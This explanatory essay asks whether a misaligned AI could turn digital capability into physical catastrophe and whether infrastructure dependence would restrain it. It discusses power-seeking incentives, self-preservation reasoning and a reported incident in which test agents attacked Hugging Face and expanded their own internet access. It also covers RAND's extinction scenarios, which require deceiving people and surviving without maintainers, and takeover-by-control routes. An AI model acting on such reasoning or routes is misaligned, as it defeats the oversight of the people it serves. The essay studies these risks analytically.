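# Turning Digital Capability into Physical Action: Whether a Misaligned AI Could Do It, and Whether It Would Risk the Infrastructure It Runs On

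## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or permanently take control of human affairs away from them. Many involve a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The system begins as software on computers that somebody else owns, and the scenario requires it to have large effects on the physical world. Some critics doubt that it could cause those effects. Others doubt that it would try, because the damage would extend to the data centres it runs on.

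Claim one is about the software's ability:

- 1a. A catastrophe requires large physical effects: people die, or lose control of territory, weapons, factories and supplies.
- 1b. The skill of an AI system is digital. It writes, plans, persuades and operates other software.
- 1c. Digital skill turns into physical effects slowly and unreliably.
- Therefore the digital-to-physical gap, the difference between what an AI can do in software and what it can bring about in the material world, limits the danger.

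Claim two is about its motive:

- 2a. An AI that seeks resources needs its resource base: the chips, data centres, networks, electricity, supply chains and labour that keep it running.
- 2b. Disruption on a catastrophic scale would destroy that base.
- Therefore such an AI would avoid causing the disruption.

Each conclusion needs one more premise. Slow conversion only postpones a catastrophe unless people notice the slow part while it is happening and can still stop it (premise 1d). For claim two, an AI could need its resource base and still damage it, either through miscalculation or because it expects to gain more than it loses. The claim therefore also needs the premise that the AI foresees the damage and that its goals give it more reason to keep running than to do whatever causes the damage (premise 2c).

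### Misalignment, optimisers and instrumental goals

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developer intended, but it need not be malicious. For example, a developer who wants working code but rewards code that passes tests may end up with a system whose goal is to pass tests. The developer may not notice the difference until the system finds a way to pass the tests without writing working code. How well a system achieves its goals is a separate question, and the two claims matter most for systems that are very good at it.

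An optimiser is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. A chess program that compares the positions its moves would lead to is an optimiser, but a thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees is not, because it doesn't compare the outcomes of its actions. Only claim two depends on this distinction, because a system that never weighs consequences has no reason to spare a power grid, even one it depends on. Claim one applies with or without an optimiser, since any software has to cross the digital-to-physical gap.

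Optimisers with quite different goals can seek the same things. An AI system that designs drugs, one that trades shares and one that looks for proofs of theorems would all benefit from more computing power and from money to buy it, and none of them could do anything further once someone switched it off. Money, computing power and continued operation are instrumental goals, meaning that the systems seek them because they help to achieve something else.

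An AI's incentive to keep running can be derived from an expected-value calculation. Suppose an AI expects to achieve an amount V of its goal if it keeps running and a smaller amount W if it stops, and that it will keep running with probability p. It then expects to achieve pV + (1 − p)W. A step that raises p by d adds d(V − W), and an optimiser takes the step whenever that gain exceeds the amount of the goal the step sacrifices. This calculation doesn't require the AI to fear death. The incentive nearly disappears when V and W are almost equal, because the task is almost done or a copy will continue it.

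*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) made this idea the centre of a full argument for concern. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power today, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and execute plans using models of the world, and those models represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power would lead to. He hypothesises that such systems will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and maintain power, because power helps them pursue their objectives more effectively. He contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

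The argument itself has six premises, which Carlsmith dates to 2070:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. Strong incentives to build and deploy them exist.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
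5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability that all his premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

The first claim, if true, makes it less likely that a misaligned AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage and that this would grow into permanent human disempowerment. The second claim barely affects Carlsmith's argument, because the catastrophe he has in mind is that disempowerment, which can happen with all infrastructure intact.

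Instrumental goals have also begun to appear in real AI systems. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks with no legitimate solution attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described agents that set up a shared message board, worked to improve their own internet access in case it proved useful, and gave up their own working environments to pass information to the rest. Giving up those environments fits the calculation above fairly well, since an agent loses little by stopping if others can finish its task. The episode lasted days and concerned cheating on a test, so it is weak evidence about an AI that seeks resources over years.

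### Who makes the claims

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has disputed the idea of an AI takeover for more than a decade. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised an article in which he gave five reasons against it, the first being that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computational power. A later essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, makes a stronger argument. Lee grants that superior intelligence would help anyone who wanted to take over the world, but argues that control of the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. He adds that few if any robots have the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. This observation about robots supports premises 1c and 2a equally well.

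Lee explained the mechanism while discussing the essay with readers. One of them had pointed to *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. The post compares a large population of AI systems to a huge and growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks people should worry about the other planet, and so about the AI systems.

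Lee asked how those systems would build an army if they had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. A large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and somebody would report it. Building on a remote island would avoid neighbours, but the island would first need ports and airports, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could accumulate small arms, but probably not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

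This illustrates premise 1d, that the slow part is also the visible part. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he cannot. He also chose a demanding example, since building a top-tier military is close to the most conspicuous project possible. The case for 1c looks different for a catastrophe that needs less equipment.

His version of claim one is also conditional. He finds it plausible that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned against them, and his remedy is to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. On his account, then, the gap protects people as long as they don't close it themselves. One reader objected that this restriction would mean giving up a large part of what AI and robotics could add to the economy.

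Someone can accept claim one and still think highly of AI. In *Rethinking AI*, the writer Sarah Constantin gave up her earlier view that machine learning lacked some special ingredient of human intelligence, and she now expects the industry to create full minds eventually. Her one remaining reservation is that AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a wider view of who argues what. It covers all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a fact,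 a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and added premises that the speaker had left unstated. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 209 of them about existential risk. The models also grouped chains of reasoning that rely on the same causal mechanism.

Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted chains, and both accepted 196 without reservation. They checked the extraction but not the later grouping, so the grouped chains are one unchecked step further from what any guest said. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the reasoning is sound.

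The chain of reasoning closest to claim one came from two speakers. It starts from the premise that human-level general AI, and AI that improves itself, need massive specialised computing facilities that take years to build. Physical and network constraints would then keep such a system from spreading or escaping quickly, giving society time to observe, debate and respond. This last step is the same as premise 1d. But the bottleneck here is on the growth of the AI itself, whereas Lee's is on what an AI could do to the world around it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun came closer to Lee's argument when he said that building a biological weapon takes real-world expertise that a language model cannot provide.

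The closest argument to claim two came from a single speaker, who said that current and near-future AI systems cannot survive, reproduce or sustain themselves without human infrastructure. The speaker thought superintelligence would probably arrive before that changed, so even a very powerful AI would still depend on people. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. This argument includes premises 2a and 2b, but the speaker uses them to conclude that an AI-driven collapse would not end the human species. Nothing in the argument suggests that the AI would avoid causing the collapse. One other speaker reasoned that a system which destroys its local environment kills itself and cannot spread across the globe. This argument also describes an outcome without addressing the system's motives.

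The motive step also appears in reader comments on essays about AI risk. These readers argue for a temporary version of claim two, in which an intelligent enough AI would realise it needs humans to run its infrastructure, at least until general-purpose robots can take over the work.

None of these chains is common in the podcast. The mechanism in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues its own goals and displaces humanity draws on twelve speakers, and the denial that any credible near-term path to superintelligence exists draws on ten. How often podcast guests make an argument is a poor guide to its quality. The types of claim the two sides dispute are more informative. Causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk, meaning those that do not derive from another disagreement. Disputes over present facts are much rarer than expected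 from the number of factual premises. Premises 1c and 2b are causal claims, and evidence can bear on them.

### Ability and motive

The claims are logically independent, so refuting one does not refute the other. An AI might have strong reasons to cause a disaster but lack the means, in which case claim two is false but people are still protected because claim one is true. Or it might have the means but hold back to preserve its own power supply, in which case claim one is false and claim two is true.

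The two claims share some of their support. AI systems lack physical labour of their own, which makes turning digital capability into physical action slow and also makes people part of the resource base. Capable, cheap robots would weaken both claims, so someone who counts them as two separate protections is probably counting some of the same protection twice.

Claim two is also hard to reconcile with another common reassurance. Five speakers in Koçak and colleagues' data argued that because AI is designed rather than evolved, it has no drive towards self-preservation or domination, and so no motive to threaten anyone. But an AI that does not care whether it keeps running has no reason of its own to protect a data centre. Relying on claim two means accepting the core of Carlsmith's hypothesis, that continued operation and resources are worth something to the AI, and hoping that the same incentive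 will restrain it.

An AI's dependence on infrastructure may restrain it from causing destruction, but if anything gives it a reason to seek control. A firm that buys out a rival wants the rival's factories in working order, but the rival still loses control of them. Similarly, an AI that needs electricity has reason to keep the power stations running and to make sure that nobody can use them to switch it off. Whether damage to infrastructure that people and AI share would defeat an AI's purpose depends on what the AI would lose and what it could replace, but answering that question would not settle who ends up in charge.

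### Three thresholds

Much of the confusion around both claims comes from using "catastrophe" for several different things an AI might achieve. The least demanding is causing physical effects, which means changing something in the material world, whether through people, connected equipment or robots. These effects can range from one ruined machine to mass death, but even an AI that killed a great many people might control nothing afterwards.

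Holding control is a second threshold. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse, whether or not humans survive. Such control may not depend on advanced robotics. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions while people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do at a reasonable cost, though it would take tens of millions of willing people and he hopes that nobody would put up with it.

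The third threshold is surviving without people. Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves if every human disappeared.

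## How much physical action different catastrophes require

According to premise 1a, a catastrophe requires large physical effects. How large depends on the catastrophe. Four outcomes, from the least demanding to the most, give an idea of the range:

1. A large IT outage. Computers at many organisations stop working at once. Nobody has to build, move or break anything.
2. A collapse of essential services, such as electricity, water and hospital care, that lasts long enough to kill people in large numbers. A software fault can stop these services, but something has to keep them stopped while engineers try to restart them.
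3. Takeover with humans alive. Someone has to carry out the AI's decisions and prevent other people from reversing them. That someone can be human.
4. Extinction. Every person has to die, including people in remote places who hear what is happening and hide.

Catastrophes further down the list require physical action that reaches more people and continues for longer against their resistance. The order isn't strict, because a takeover could need less physical action than a long collapse of services if people hand over authority voluntarily. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. Institutions could delegate more and more decisions to AI until people have no realistic way to take them back, even while those people remain alive and prosperous.

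### An outage caused by software alone

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon security software. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reports that the company blamed a bug that let its systems send bad data to millions of customers' machines. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the update put Windows machines into a loop of failed restarts. A computer can't download a correction in the usual way until it starts successfully.

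Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The damage was broad, according to Microsoft, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

The physical consequences followed within hours. Fortune (2024) reported that emergency response lines went down, hospitals delayed procedures, and airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights. The outage also took television broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks and shops. American, Delta and United halted their flights for a time, and airline staff checked passengers in by hand. Many organisations were paralysed for hours, and some took days to recover. Delta cancelled more than 4,600 flights from the Friday of the update through Sunday.

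A digital fault grounded aircraft almost immediately, without robots or hired helpers, which is a counterexample to premise 1c, at least if the premise is meant to hold everywhere. Turning digital capability into physical action is slow when somebody has to build something, but stopping a service that already runs on software can be very quick because people have already connected the software to the check-in desk and the hospital schedule.

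The outage is much weaker evidence about permanent harm. The fault left the hardware intact, and everyone involved wanted the repair to succeed. Microsoft worked with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses on the most effective fixes. An AI trying to prolong such an outage would have to disable systems faster than people restored them, or do damage that software alone can't repair. CrowdStrike also said it would stagger future updates, so that a similar fault would reach fewer machines before someone noticed it.

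The comparison is also limited because CrowdStrike's customers had installed the software themselves and let it update automatically. A misaligned AI would first have to get that access, either by breaking in or by being given it.

### Whether an AI without a body threatens survival

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that an AI that can act only digitally threatens digital services but not human survival. On this view, people would lose online banking, messaging and much of their entertainment, but they would manage without them as their grandparents did.

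This argument works better for the species than for individual people. The grandparents had paper records and staff who knew the manual procedures. A modern hospital or water company that has given these up can't restore them quickly, and some of the people who rely on it may die in the meantime. During the CrowdStrike outage, airline staff could check passengers in by hand, but a person whose emergency call doesn't connect may have no other way to get help. The number of people a digital failure kills therefore depends partly on which manual alternatives organisations have kept.

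*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the US policy research organisation RAND, warns that future failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks and worsen weaknesses elsewhere. Another RAND publication uses a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones and the control systems of water and power supplies. Neither publication is evidence that an AI could gain such control, which is the hardest step and one the scenario assumes has already happened.

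"Digital-only" is also ambiguous. If it means that nobody acts on the AI's output and no equipment is connected to it, then the AI is harmless but also useless, unlike the systems companies spend billions of dollars on. If it only means that the AI has no robots, the AI can still affect the world through anyone or anything that responds to its output. Sienicki and Sienicki give roughly this answer to the objection that AI has no body. They regard a body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

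As evidence, they cite early experiments in which language models learned to call outside software and use the results. They warn that these experiments don't show that a model could reliably operate critical infrastructure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much more than the models in those experiments, but their target was also software.

An AI that caused mass death by making services fail would still be far from causing extinction. People live in many places and in very different conditions, and a village that grows its own food and has no mains electricity would lose little in a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They treat irreversible collapse as a separate outcome, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable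 civilisation. The AI would not have to stay active throughout, because one action could start failures that spread through existing dependencies. But anyone who proposes such a cascade has to specify what starts it, how it spreads and which barriers fail, and can't do that just by pointing to a few days of cancelled flights.

### From intelligence to effective power

The CrowdStrike update was not intelligent, so intelligence can't be the only thing that determines how much a piece of software can do to the world. Sienicki and Sienicki organise the other factors in one expression:

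P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

P is a system's effective power, and F stands for some way of combining the following factors:

- c is cognitive capability, such as skill at prediction, reasoning and planning.
- a is autonomy, meaning how far the system selects and carries out actions without supervision. The same model has more of it when surrounding software gives it tools and memory than when it answers single questions.
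- r is access to resources. These include computing power, data, money, tools, infrastructure and help from people.
- d is delegated authority, meaning the decisions that a person or organisation lets the system make on their behalf. What the system can technically do may go beyond what anyone authorised.
- k is coordination and coupling. Several systems may act together, and organisations may depend on one another so closely that an error in one spreads to the rest.
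- η, the Greek letter eta, is everything around the system, including institutions and the controls meant to restrain it.

The expression is a checklist written in mathematical notation. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the form of F or a scale for the factors, so nobody can use it to calculate how powerful a system is or to compare two systems. They also don't assume that every factor has to be present, or that more of a factor always means more risk. For example, extra resources might be used for better monitoring.

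But the checklist helps show what claim one assumes. If effective power were a simple product of the factors, a system with no physical resources would have no power, however intelligent it was. The strongest form of claim one treats physical access this way. Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal multiplication rule because the factors matter differently in different cases. In the CrowdStrike outage, for example, the update had almost no cognitive capability or autonomy, but it had permission to change software on millions of machines belonging to organisations that many other people depended on.

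The more defensible version of claim one is that intelligence adds little physical power while a system's resources and authority stay small. The people who deploy the system mostly decide whether they do. A company that lets an AI spend money, direct staff or operate equipment increases r and d without making the AI more intelligent.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Extinction would require the most physical action of any catastrophe. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

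The three researchers asked whether an AI could kill every human being, and left aside whether it would want to. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately changing the climate.

The team looked at three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control when safeguards are weak. The team found no plausible route from any of these to extinction. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

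The researchers were less reassuring about pathogens. They judged a designed pandemic a plausible extinction threat but could not determine whether it was a likely one. The main obstacle they identified is that some communities would isolate themselves. To find and kill these people, the AI would need either human help or generally capable robots, and the pandemic would already have killed most of the humans who might have helped. By then, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

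A speaker in the podcast data gathered by Koçak and colleagues gave another reason for doubt, saying that even capable actors avoid biological weapons because they can't protect themselves and because international bans forbid them. Neither reason applies easily to a misaligned AI. It can't catch a disease, though it could lose the people who maintain it, and an unenforced treaty between governments gives it no reason to hold back.

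Geoengineering came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. The researchers thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it. But industry can produce gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but admitted that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a very large scale and hide it from international monitoring. Lee's objection to secret armies applies here too, and premise 1d, that people notice the slow part in time to stop it, is most convincing in this case.

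From the scenarios the team derived four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning equipment whose physical behaviour is controlled by software
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't detect it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging" and says that none could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and considers it "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on all the suggested causes, similarly describes extinction as seemingly unlikely but impossible to rule out.

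The team examined its scenarios one at a time, but acknowledged that a real adversary might combine them. Each method would then have less to achieve, and survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The difficulty of any single scenario therefore overstates the difficulty of causing extinction, though nobody has estimated by how much.

Vermeer does not think the remaining possibility justifies halting AI development, because people care a lot about the benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research. Most of these measures would make extinction harder whether or not an AI was trying to cause it.

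### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply the following month. It objected that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three methods. This is a fair criticism. Finding three scenarios unconvincing can't confirm the hypothesis that no extinction scenario exists, because a fourth might work, though a single convincing scenario would refute it. But the possibility of an unnamed method is not much evidence that one exists, and one reader asked the Observatory for a concrete example.

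The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, if it wanted to. Those who seize power, the Observatory argued, seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. By its count, the bombing killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength, and perhaps by manipulating what people believe or hiring them to do its work.

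The bombing of Rotterdam killed few people relative to the population, but behind the threat stood an air force and an invading army that had taken years of industrial effort to build. The comparison supports the view that control takes fewer deaths than extinction, but it is very little help in estimating how much physical power an AI would need before anyone surrendered to it. The occupation also ended after five years, whereas a takeover in the sense used here has to be irreversible.

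Another reader accused the Observatory of unfairly changing the standard. The reader said that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone, and that a nuclear weapon is no more destructive after a takeover than before it. The Observatory answered that an AI in power has options that an outsider lacks. It can order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons for an invented reason. If nobody can reverse its control, it can also take as long as it wants.

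This last point matters a lot for claim one, because slow conversion protects people only while they can still interrupt it, and after a takeover they can't. RAND's requirements also seem easier to meet after a takeover. An AI that already governs doesn't have to hide or do without human maintainers on the day it takes control. It can keep them at work until machines can replace them. Over decades, it could then acquire, one at a time, the four abilities that would be so hard to assemble in secret.

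Extinction would still not follow automatically. An AI in control would need a reason to kill people, or at least a use for the planet that left no room for them, and in the meantime it would have a reason to keep its maintainers alive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), however, treats loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligence in the near term and expects it to end in extinction, citing earlier work for the reasons. The Observatory's reply argues only that extinction becomes possible after a takeover, which is enough to show that RAND's conclusion doesn't cover every route to extinction.

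### Which outcomes slow conversion prevents

Even if claim one is true, it doesn't protect against a large IT outage. It gives some protection against a collapse of essential services, because engineers can repair equipment and an AI without physical labour can't easily stop them. But repairs only limit how long the collapse lasts, and people can die even in a short one. No outage as large as CrowdStrike's has yet involved an opponent working to undo the repairs, so we don't know how well repairs would go against one.

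The claim is strongest for an AI that tries to kill everyone while people still run the world. Such an AI would have to reach isolated survivors after its own helpers and power supply were gone, and today's machines can't do that. This protection could weaken as robots become more common, and RAND researchers have raised the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

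Takeover is the difficult case because the slow conversion of digital capability into physical action blocks some routes to it more than others. It makes it very hard for an AI to conquer anyone with an army it has built itself, the route Lee argues against. It does much less to prevent a takeover through people who follow the AI's instructions, or through authority that institutions have already delegated and can no longer withdraw. If a takeover succeeds by one of these routes, the physical obstacles to extinction would only delay it, and nobody would be in a position to use the delay.

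## Why better thinking does not speed up physical work in proportion

Premise 1c, that digital skill turns into physical effects slowly and unreliably, is most plausible when somebody has to build a machine, grow cells or test a new design. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer will not finish the engineer's project a thousand times sooner. The speedup depends on how much of the engineer's time goes to thinking, and a good deal of it usually goes to waiting.

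### What thinking can't hurry

Experimenters can't control the speed of many experiments. An automated laboratory can grow more cells at once, but it can't make each one divide faster. *Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, includes Moderna's COVID vaccine in a list of very fast engineering projects. Only 45 days passed between the sequencing of the virus and the first manufactured batch. The clinical trials then took most of the rest of 2020, because researchers had to wait to see which volunteers fell ill. A faster designer would have saved some of the 45 days but almost none of the time spent on trials.

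Projects also face delays because some of the knowledge they need is tacit, meaning that people have learned it by doing and have not written it down. Examples include how a cell culture looks the day before it goes bad, how hard to tighten a seal, and which of a machine's alarms to ignore. Chip factories depend heavily on such knowledge. An AI that learns from text can't have read it. The AI can ask the people who have it, but they often struggle to put it into words. Otherwise it has to rediscover the knowledge by trial and error, which uses up material and time. This is one reason a correct written procedure can still fail in a beginner's hands, a problem researchers have tested for in laboratory trials with novices. But the delay shrinks after the first success, because an AI that has learned to control a machine well can copy the skill to other machines of the same kind, whereas a human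 expert has to train every apprentice separately.

Equipment also takes time to build. A commenter whom *Contra EY* quotes at length argues that an AI could not make a factory produce arbitrary goods simply by hacking it. According to the commenter, no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Workers still load raw materials, move unfinished goods between production lines, and test or assemble the results. Even a highly automated factory makes a particular set of products and needs physical adjustment before it can make others, so an AI that took over its software would mostly get more of what it already makes. Buying the factory would not avoid the delay, since the new owner would still have to retool it.

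Production can be slow even with the right machines in place. The same commenter puts the time from raw material to finished chip at about 14 to 24 weeks. Customers rarely notice, because the plant always has chips in progress, but the delay becomes obvious when demand jumps. A superintelligent AI might find a way to cut production time to ten weeks or even one, but someone would first have to build and install the faster machines, which also takes time.

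Noisy measurement adds to the delay because one test is often not enough. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate from a disease from 10% to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs more than 13,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial can't reliably distinguish the drug's effect from luck, however intelligent the person reading the results. A clever researcher might instead look for a blood marker that responds within days, but would first need another trial to check that the marker predicts deaths.

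Finally, some errors can't be undone. An AI can lose a million board games while learning to play, but it can't start again after ruining its only laboratory. Much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) rests on a similar point about people, that developers get no second try at making an AI safe once it is able to kill everyone. The point also applies to a misaligned AI that acts in secret, because people may shut it down after a visible failure. Yudkowsky observes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's AI chips, since people would notice. A secretive AI has reason to test its plan thoroughly beforehand, but the tests are physical too, and people may also notice them.

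### What remains when thinking is almost instant

Computer scientists have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster, known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that depends on physical processes, and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes. A ten-year project with two years of experiments, deliveries and construction and eight years of thinking has s = 0.2. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), the eight years shrink to about three days but the two years remain, so the project runs about 5 times faster. Making the thinking another thousand times faster would save less than three more days.

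The physical share matters much more than the speed of thought:

| Physical share of the project (s) | Speed-up when k = 1,000 | Limit, however fast the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |

The formula treats physical time as fixed, so it underestimates the speed-up from an AI that thinks better as well as faster. Suppose better planning lets the project succeed with a quarter of the experiments and construction. Two years of physical work then become six months, and the speed-up rises from 5 to almost 20. In general, if better thinking divides the physical time by m, the speed-up becomes 1/(s/m + (1 − s)/k). Running experiments side by side also raises m, provided there is enough equipment and no experiment depends on another's result.

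Once k is large, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on s and m. Someone who says an AI would be limited by physical work and someone who says it would hardly need to experiment disagree about m, though they may agree completely about how fast it thinks.

### How far digital work can replace physical work

The serial-time formula describes how long one project takes. Economists more often ask how much an economy can produce, and for that they use a production function, which relates output to the inputs that go into it. A common form is

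Y = [aD^r + (1 − a)P^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, D is digital work, P is physical work, and a sets how much weight digital work has. The number r determines how well one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually state this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). A low elasticity means that the two kinds of work need each other, and a high one means that more of either can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

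Suppose that a = 0.5 and that P stays at 1. When D is also 1, output is 1 at any elasticity. If D then rises a thousandfold or a millionfold, the results differ enormously:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when D = 1,000 | Output when D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 0.6 | about 2.8 | about 2.8 |
| 1 | about 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 266 | about 250,000 |

When the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so the digital term shrinks towards zero as D grows, and output can't exceed (1 − a)^(1/r) × P. When the elasticity is 1 or higher, output has no ceiling as D grows. At exactly 1, the formula becomes D^a × P^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

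Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Kording comes from AI research and Marinescu from economics, and they wanted to find out why the two fields expect such different futures. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers all work people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers all work that needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, even though both take a lot of thought. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and a production function like the one above joins the two sectors.

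They call the limit on what intelligence can add to output "intelligence saturation." If physical work stays the same and the intelligence and physical sectors need each other, each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the one before, until further additions achieve almost nothing. An arm or an excavator shovel does the physical work, and intelligence reduces the waste in it, but once that waste is gone, more intelligence can't save anything further. For example, food takes both a cook and a recipe, and they know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much people enjoy eating.

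The thousandfold rise in D is plausible. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of having an AI do a given task currently halves about every six months. At that rate, the same money buys roughly a thousand times as much AI work after five years. By contrast, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over the thirty years to 2025, and it is now falling more slowly.

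Kording and Marinescu argue that economists can justify expecting mild effects from AI by treating intelligence and physical work as complements, while AI experts can justify expecting an explosion by treating them as substitutes. So the dispute is largely about the elasticity of substitution between the two, which they acknowledge nobody has measured. They use 0.6, the middle of a range of estimates for how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligence input. But factory workers do physical work as well as thinking, so the estimate partly measures how well machines replace physical labour. Any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling, but the model assumes that the true value is below 1.

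*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article in the magazine Transformer, argues that replacement should get harder as it proceeds because people replace the easiest tasks first. This makes a low elasticity plausible for an economy in which AI has already taken over most of what it can do easily. It tells us less about the effect of the early replacements.

The evidence they collect is suggestive at best. Research productivity falls by 8 to 10% a year, so the same progress takes ever more researchers. But this could happen even in laboratories with unlimited equipment, if ideas are becoming harder to find. US workers interviewed in 2024 reported time savings from generative AI that averaged 1.4% across the whole workforce, but this average includes people who didn't use AI, and the tools have improved a lot since. The history of computing is better evidence.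 The cost of computation halved about every two years for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. But a computer in 1995 could do only a small part of an office worker's thinking, so digital work (D) grew far less than computing power did.

Other recent models choose different elasticities, and this changes their conclusions:

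- *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes, like Kording and Marinescu, that physical capital and thinking complement each other. It counts computers and robots as physical capital, so even an economy where AI can do all the thinking still needs hardware for the AI to operate.
- *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 for research, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive work and 0.3 on physical work. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, cognitive effort has to grow about 43% faster to maintain the same technological progress. Raising the rate of progress tenfold would take about 80 times as much cognitive effort instead of about 22 times. That is a substantial cost but not a ceiling.
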